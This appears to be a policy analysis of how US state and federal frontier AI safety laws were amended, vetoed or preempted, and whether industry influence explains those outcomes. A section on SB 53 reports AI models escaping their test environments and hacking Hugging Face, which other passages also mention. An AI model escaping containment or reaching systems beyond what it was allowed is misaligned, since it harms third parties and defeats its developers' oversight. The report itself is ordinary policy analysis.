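| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶, or likely to perform as well | Developers of models above 10²⁶ that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ with over $100 million in computing costs | As in SB 53 |
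| Before training or release | Rule out hazardous capabilities or take precautions; no training or release at an unreasonable risk | Safety protocol and ability to shut down before training; no release at an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety protocol; no release at an unreasonable risk | As in SB 53 |
| Independent audits | Not required every year | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
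| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation |
| Damages under the act | Yes | Yes, if the attorney general sues | No | No | No |

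The penalties shrank the most. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation, 100 times the maximum in SB 53. Even $100 million is only about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. The removal of the ban on risky releases probably mattered more to developers than the lower penalties.

### How legislators changed SB 1047

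The first versions of SB 1047 regulated training as well as release. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the March text, which required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer had to certify its answer, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't rule out such a capability had to take precautions, and it could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

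Legislators amended the bill at least nine times between March and August, judging by the versions in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and the bill itself. One of the earlier amendments limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Start-ups and open-source programmers had complained that the March text would cover cheaper models as training methods improved. Wiener was very likely responding to these complaints, because the largest developers' best models would soon cost more than $100 million anyway.

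In July Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It asked them to:

- limit enforcement before any harm had happened
- abolish the Frontier Model Division
- drop a rule on fair pricing of computing power and models
- drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing companies
- let the quality of a developer's safety protocol count when a court judged whether it had taken reasonable care.

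The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), includes most of this. The attorney general could seek penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though a court could still order a developer to comply before then. The bill leaves the identity checks intact but drops the pricing rule and the Division. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency takes over part of the Division's role. The quality of the safety protocol is the first of four factors in judging reasonable care.

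Wiener said at the time that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. His statement and the many matching changes strongly suggest that Anthropic's letter altered the bill. The case that its money did is weak, because the letter publicly gave reasons for the changes and Wiener needed at least one leading developer to call his bill workable, either of which could have persuaded him. Cost may also explain part of the change, since the amendments came out of the Assembly's budget committee and a new state office is expensive, but saving money doesn't explain the new wording on reasonable care.

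Wiener also removed the threat of perjury charges after start-up investors, including Y Combinator, warned that founders could go to prison. This was an exaggeration, because perjury requires a deliberate lie, but it persuaded people who were thinking of starting a company. The bill also lost its ban on starting risky training. Anthropic had objected generally to enforcement before harm occurs, but that is only weak evidence that Anthropic caused this change.

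Not every amendment helped developers. The March version required developers to conduct audits "as appropriate", while the final version required an independent audit every year. This is strong evidence that companies did not control the bill in the legislature.

### The veto

The California Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Musk's company xAI would have had to comply with it. Anthropic had first asked for amendments, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks from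 frontier AI.

Opponents then took their case to the governor. The industry warned that the bill could drive AI companies out of the state, according to The Japan Times (2024). Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and longtime friend of Newsom's. Eight California members of Congress also intervened, an unusual move for a state bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

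Newsom gave a different reason in the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, although smaller specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments".

If these were Newsom's main reasons, he should have wanted a later law to cover small models or risky uses. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, written in 2024, Mowshowitz refused to believe that Newsom thought the bill wasn't comprehensive enough, and SB 53 makes that doubt much more reasonable. Newsom could answer that a disclosure rule aimed at the wrong models does less damage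 than a ban on release, so SB 53 is strong but not conclusive evidence that his stated reasons weren't decisive.

The cause of the veto is harder to establish, and the evidence that academics caused it is weak. Academics were divided over the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li would help him develop an alternative. But Li had also founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, so in her case academics' objections are hard to separate from investors'.

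Newsom also had political reasons for the veto, since a governor with national ambitions needs donors and California gets a large part of its tax revenue from the technology industry. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he didn't object to AI laws in general, but most of those bills dealt with uses such as deepfakes and cost frontier developers little. There is therefore strong evidence that industry opposition contributed to the veto, but only weak evidence that donations or lobbying fees did, because the fear of losing companies, a form of structural power, would explain it too.

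After the bill passed both houses, its opponents had to persuade only the governor. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades. State constitutions also contain the kind of veto points that Winters and Page describe in the US Constitution.

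### SB 53 and the governor's experts

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, it covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing center. It became a frontier safety bill in July. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener credits the new text to the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

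The group's approach was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a later Carnegie report, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic, also contributed to this report. One of its advisers, Dean Ball, has gone to OpenAI, and another contributor has gone to the state office that receives California's incident reports. These moves came after the group made its recommendations, so they are weak evidence that developers shaped the recommendations.

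SB 53 never contained SB 1047's ban on risky releases or its shutdown requirement. No company had to ask for their removal, because Wiener knew that Newsom had vetoed a bill with both. The veto very likely shaped SB 53, so anyone who influenced the veto also influenced the later bill. A search limited to lobbying in 2025 would miss that influence.

The July version did require independent audits, starting in 2030. The Assembly removed this requirement when it amended the bill on September 5, the date given in the Senate analysis of California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The inference that academics did not cause the change is strong, because the experts had recommended more outside verification of developers' safety claims. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry, and TechNet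 was among the trade associations that opposed the bill. The inference that lobbying removed the audits fits the timing and is plausible, but it is weak because Newsom may have insisted on a lighter law without being asked, and neither his office nor the companies have published their negotiations.

Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers, while SB 53's special protections cover employees whose job is to address the most serious safety risks. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else may have to rely on ordinary employment law. Companies stood to benefit from this change, but that alone is weak evidence that they requested it.

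OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had agreed to federal testing or signed the EU's code of practice. It got only a small part of this. The state may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, but agreeing to federal testing or signing the EU code doesn't exempt a developer from the rest of the law. Avoiding duplicate reports is a common goal, so this provision is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

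Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the bill lost its audit requirement. The company probably did not make that change a condition of its endorsement, since it later supported an Illinois bill that required yearly audits.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law was close to what his own experts had recommended, except on audits. His political interest in leading on AI without driving companies away explains this outcome at least as well as lobbying does.

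### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that reached Hochul was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Bores and Gounardes had already dropped a requirement for independent audits before the June vote. There is too little evidence to infer, even weakly, who persuaded them to do so.

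Developers and their allies publicly opposed the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, ran online ads against it. Anthropic took no position in June 2025, but its co-founder Jack Clark called the bill too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. Bores answered that the bill didn't apply to those companies. In November, while Hochul was still deciding on the bill, Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores.

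Hochul signed the bill on December 19 after legislators agreed to amend it. In her approval memo, she wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendments on January 6, 2026, and she signed them on March 27.

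Much of the RAISE Act's new text came from California's SB 53. A revenue threshold replaced one based on training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The new text also dropped the ban on risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the new maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

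Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul said they would give the country's leading technology states a common standard. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because the result would look the same whether companies asked her to copy California's law or she wanted to copy it herself. President Trump had also signed an order against state AI laws eight days earlier, and two states with the same law may be harder to attack than one with an unusual law. There is fairly strong evidence that industry pressure contributed, since Andrews reports it and nearly all of Hochul's changes favored the industry. The evidence for the influence of campaign money is weak. Leading the Future's threat against Bores came at a useful time for the bill's opponents, but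 nobody has shown that it influenced Hochul.

A start-up could raise $2 billion, spend half of it on training a model and still have no revenue. The revenue threshold in the final act would exempt that start-up from most duties, but the original version would not have. Google and OpenAI would have to comply under both versions. The change helps well-funded start-ups and their investors, and may slightly disadvantage the largest developers. This is strong evidence against the idea that the established companies wrote the rule to keep out competitors. It is only weak evidence that venture capitalists requested it, since New York took the threshold from California.

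The sponsors saved some of the stricter provisions. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can also enforce parts of it. Hochul would have had little reason to keep these differences if she had simply done what the industry wanted.

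OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's final deal, which by then required little more of them than California's law did, though they also called for a federal law. Still, both states had created binding duties that part of the industry had fought. The surviving duties, mainly to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents, are the cheaper ones to comply with. Wealth defense would predict this, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because legislators who need a compromise usually drop the most disputed provisions first, and those tend to be the expensive ones.

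### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the yearly audits start in January 2028. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will enforce the act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private citizens can't sue under it.

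TechNet, a trade association, specifically opposed the bill's audit provision. TJ Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, quotes its objection that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is reasonable, because auditors need standards to judge against and the field has few. Legislators still passed the bill with the audits included. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

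At the ceremony Pritzker accused many federal politicians of being "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. A rich company also supported his own bill, although the bill imposed costs on that company. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, Carson reports. Few developers would give up that market to avoid writing safety reports, so the three laws will influence practice in other states.

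The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still covered only these three states in late October. Utah's bill failed under White House pressure.

### The first serious test of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but California has not announced any penalty under it. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The state could be investigating this or another case without saying so. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027.

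SB 53's limits became obvious in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of this triggered the law, and OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. Pho reports that the state concluded the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model generally counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured.

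SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that hacking one company did not increase that risk, but they would have had a harder case. Wiener told Pho that the state should have kept to his original bill. SB 53's narrower definition may therefore have done harm, since the public learned of the hack only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

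In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. According to Constantin, it was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. The proposal covers only conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI had already made public a hack that fits this description, so it lost little by supporting the change and may have improved its reputation. But the change would also require OpenAI and all its large rivals to monitor models before release, which SB 53 does not currently require.

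Newsom changed position as well. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also signed two bills that create a framework for independent organizations to verify the safety of AI systems (SB 813) and a state registry of AI auditors (AB 1405).

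In November his administration published recommendations that go further than SB 1047 in some respects. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would only have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the attorney general would have needed a court order to force a shutdown.

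The companies that opposed SB 1047 became much richer between the veto and these recommendations. If their wealth had been the main reason for the veto, Newsom should have been even less willing to propose such rules in 2026. Escaped models and public alarm better explain his change of mind. He also risked less, because his last term ends in January 2027 and his successor will have to persuade the legislature and face the industry's lobbyists.

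## Federal preemption and other barriers to binding rules

The US Constitution is the fourth of Winters and Page's channels and, unlike lobbying, elections and opinion shaping, it works without anyone spending money on it. It gives opponents of a new law several places to stop it, protects political spending as speech, and lets Congress override the states. Both people who want no rules for frontier models and people who want to keep existing state rules can use these provisions. Since May 2025, members of Congress have proposed binding federal rules and laws to block state ones, but Congress has passed neither.

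### Why blocking a law is cheaper than passing one

A federal bill usually has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then past the president. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a vote indefinitely. The committees and the filibuster come from the chambers' own rules, which the Constitution lets them make. If the president vetoes a bill, 34 senators can stop Congress from overriding the veto.

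Suppose a bill has a 70 percent chance at each of five steps. Its chance of becoming law is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent.

An opponent who cuts the chance at one step from 70 to 20 percent reduces the overall chance of success to about 5 percent. A supporter who makes one step certain raises it only to 24 percent. Real steps aren't independent, because a bill popular in the House tends to be popular in the Senate too. But the opponent can still choose the step with the most sympathetic officials, while the supporter has to win at every step.

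The courts can also stop a law after it passes, as the Supreme Court did with the income tax of 1894. Free speech is one possible ground. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other disputed categories of content. A developer could make a similar argument against compulsory safety reports, although describing how a model was tested is less like taking a position on a controversial subject. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. This makes it riskier for an agency to apply an old law to AI, so binding federal rules probably require a new law.

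The Constitution also protects spending to influence elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on what people spend on their own political speech. Congress therefore can't ban Leading the Future's ad spending without a new Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment, which 38 states would have to ratify.

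Unlike blocking a new rule, preemption removes laws that already exist. But Congress has to pass a preemption law first, and the obstacles that make federal AI rules hard to pass also make preemption hard to pass. Those obstacles help whoever prefers current law, and since California passed SB 53, developers have not always preferred it.

Members of Congress and President Trump have tried several combinations of federal duties and limits on the states:

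| Measure | Federal duties for frontier developers | Effect on state laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, May 2025 | None | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits and threats to withhold funds |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, outside verification | No laws specifically on AI development for three years |
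| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to stop a model | No new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, and a federal power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, emergency powers | States may go further |

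### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by one vote. One clause would have placed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws, without creating federal duties to replace them. Its supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Every clause in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

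Most of the largest companies wanted the clause. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic disagreed. Dario Amodei wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt and proposed a federal transparency rule instead.

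Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices are covered by a Tennessee law against AI imitation. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and add exceptions, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

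The opposition was weaker than the vote suggests. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the clause was likely to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators were still negotiating its terms two days earlier, which suggests that a weaker version had a real chance. The vote was still a clear defeat for some of the world's richest companies. Passing a new law to cancel existing rules despite broad opposition is a good test of the power of wealth, and these companies failed it even though their allies controlled both chambers and the presidency.

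Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were trying again by November. House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, another bill that Congress was almost certain to pass, but left it out.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn was open to some forms of preemption. A bill summary from her office describes overriding state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models while requiring developers to manage those risks, publish transparency reports and report to the Department of Homeland Security. Her objection to the moratorium is therefore weak evidence that she would reject a federal standard. Later proposals similarly combined preemption with federal requirements.

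### The order of December 2025

After Congress refused to override state AI laws, Trump ordered the attorney general on December 11, 2025, to create a task force to challenge them in court. He told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, and states that kept them could lose some of their broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

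A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to convince a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and there is no federal statute on frontier safety to conflict with. The task force could argue that a state is unlawfully regulating business in the rest of the country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

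The order did not stop New York and Illinois from completing their frontier laws in 2026. It may have had more effect on the Republican legislators who held back AI bills because they feared the White House.

Trump's aims were closer to those of OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz than to Anthropic's. In addition to their gift to Leading the Future, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is a clear case of a very rich person funding a president who then does what the person's company wants. But Trump had been removing AI rules since his first week back in office, so the gift is better evidence of access than of a change in his views.

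### A three-year freeze

By June 2026 the debate in the House had moved from whether to override the states to what developers should have to do in return. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two other members from each party joined them. The Illinois legislature had just passed its audit bill, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* suggests the draft's timing was probably no coincidence. The same week, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

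Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private body that checks whether a developer has reduced its catastrophic risks enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the federal office in charge would get $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

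The bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and injured people could have sued under state common law. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, because state attorneys general would enforce similar federal duties. Roll Call points out that the bill makes no such distinction.

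The federal duties on transparency, audits and verification would also have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress then failed to act, the old state laws could presumably take effect again. But the states would have lost three years to respond to new risks, and companies would have had little reason to build a permanent auditing business around rules that might expire.

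The draft would also have made verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Without immunity, verifiers might refuse to work in this field for fear of lawsuits. But immunity would have removed one reason for them to be strict with the developers paying for their audits.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, complained that it replaced a state floor with a federal ceiling. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had started advertising in Massachusetts that week to turn Trahan against preemption.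 Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Carson also co-leads Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. ARI is a separate organization, so this doesn't show that Anthropic paid for the ads, but supporters of regulation were also using paid advertising to apply pressure.

OpenAI wanted a federal law and had published a blueprint for one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's most important requirements as severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", presumably a test that a model must pass before the government buys it. The institute objects that these depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. If so, a company can support the requirements now without having to meet them for years. The verification organizations in Obernolte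 and Trahan's draft have the same problem, so this dependence is weak evidence that OpenAI was insincere.

Anthropic said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal law. Both companies could therefore accept preemption in principle, but they disagreed about how rigorous the federal law would have to be.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower and stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, which may have been included to attract votes.

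The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a verification organization.

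The second tier covers companies that the state laws mostly exempt. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in development costs would avoid most duties in California and New York but would need a framework and audits under the FRONTIER Act. Even if venture capitalists shaped the new threshold, it does not serve their interests well. The third tier is the opposite of what the usual theory of capture predicts, since only the largest companies would have to pay for permanent outside supervision.

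Verification organizations would decide whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is lenient for developers that expect enormous benefits. A company that believes its model will help cure several diseases can justify accepting a larger chance of disaster than a company with a modest product. The law would give verifiers little guidance on how to weigh such claims.

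The bill's strongest provision would let the government suspend a model's training, release or internal use for up to 45 days if the secretary of commerce made a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A full written finding would allow a 90-day order, which the secretary could renew only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing and then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, about 5 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, and a willful violation would be a crime.

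This section might also benefit developers, because it would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." Such decisions can be costly, as with the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June. Winters's civil oligarchs depend on impersonal laws to protect what they have, and a limit on arbitrary orders would give developers that kind of protection, even within a strict safety law.

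The bill narrowed preemption to three subjects related to catastrophic risk from frontier models: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could not impose new duties on developers in these areas, but they could protect minors, regulate the use of AI and decide which systems to buy. According to the summary, the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The summary mentions no expiry date, so preemption may also have become permanent.

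Criticism from safety and consumer groups probably caused much of this change. The sponsors had asked for feedback, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* credits seven weeks of it with narrowing preemption and improving the audit rules. The text moved in the direction these groups had demanded. In July OpenAI's models also escaped and hacked Hugging Face, which made a weak bill harder to defend. The evidence that advocates influenced the bill is at least as good as the evidence that Anthropic's letter changed SB 1047. As with SB 1047, it is much harder to tell whether money had an influence or only the arguments did.

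Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the result the best AI safety bill "ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected it to be hard to pass. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is more reserved, although ARI accepts narrow preemption under certain conditions.

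None of the ten supporting statements that Trahan published came from a frontier developer. We can't infer much from this, because companies may have opposed the bill or preferred to keep negotiating. Anthropic's leaked draft is more informative because it had weaker versions of the bill's two strongest provisions, the licensing of verifiers and emergency orders.

In late July the House referred the bill to two committees, the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republicans controlled both committees, and one of the bill's two lead sponsors was a Republican, so party alone doesn't explain its lack of progress.

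### The Senate's duty of care

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that took a different approach. It would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

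A duty of care is more flexible than a list of required documents because it can cover dangers nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. It is also less predictable, since a judge could rule years later that a developer that followed every published procedure should have done more. A duty of care could therefore cost developers much more than SB 53, depending on who could sue and what they could recover.

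John Thune, the Republican majority leader, led the talks with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers should work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

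The lobbyists involved in such talks rarely reveal their clients' positions. Stan's account relies on Reuters and comes from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the discussions. Punchbowl's report of a delay over Anthropic's disagreements is the only sign that a developer held up this measure.

In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but that passing a law could take a long time. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass no AI legislation before the elections, except possibly a weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

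### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of the leading AI companies came to the White House to agree on safety commitments that would not be set in law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term Trump now wants the government to use for AI. Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

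The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. Mark Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to develop "robust internal controls". The companies also promised to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to work to prevent their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The last promise responded to the hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed.

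No regulator can fine a company for violating the accord. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise, but a promise to "work to" prevent hacking is hard to break. The commitment to auditors is also weak without an audit standard. A model could pass an audit because it does what its designers intended, even if that is dangerous.

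The signatories disagreed about how much the accord achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as an achievement in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" but includes no commitment to adopt any. Trump said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety. A board with legal powers would have given the accord more force, but he didn't describe any such powers.

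The evidence doesn't establish that the accord displaced a binding law. A voluntary agreement does let politicians claim to have acted, and Johnson, whose decisions largely determine which bills reach the House floor, stood with Trump and the executives as they spoke to reporters. But the expectation that Congress would do nothing before the elections was already public, and members still proposed stricter bills within two months of the accord.

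A voluntary agreement has also led to something stronger before. Seven AI companies made safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and that October he ordered developers to report on their largest models. But Biden wanted such a rule, while Trump repeatedly said he did not want to stifle AI. The accord could serve as the outline of a future law on auditing, but it does not require anyone to write one.

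The executives at the lunch included Greg Brockman, whose family had given a large sum to Trump's super PAC, and Amodei, whom Basu describes as a bogeyman for Trump's movement. Executives evidently didn't need to make a large donation to be invited. Running a company that the government considered important was enough, which is closer to structural power than to the influence a donor buys. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the meeting, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

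### What changes in January 2027

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) explain in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Democratic leaders will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, so Cruz will no longer be able to cancel a session on AI. Any bill that hasn't passed by January expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

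Two groups of House members outlined AI bills on November 19. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. It would preserve stronger state laws. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

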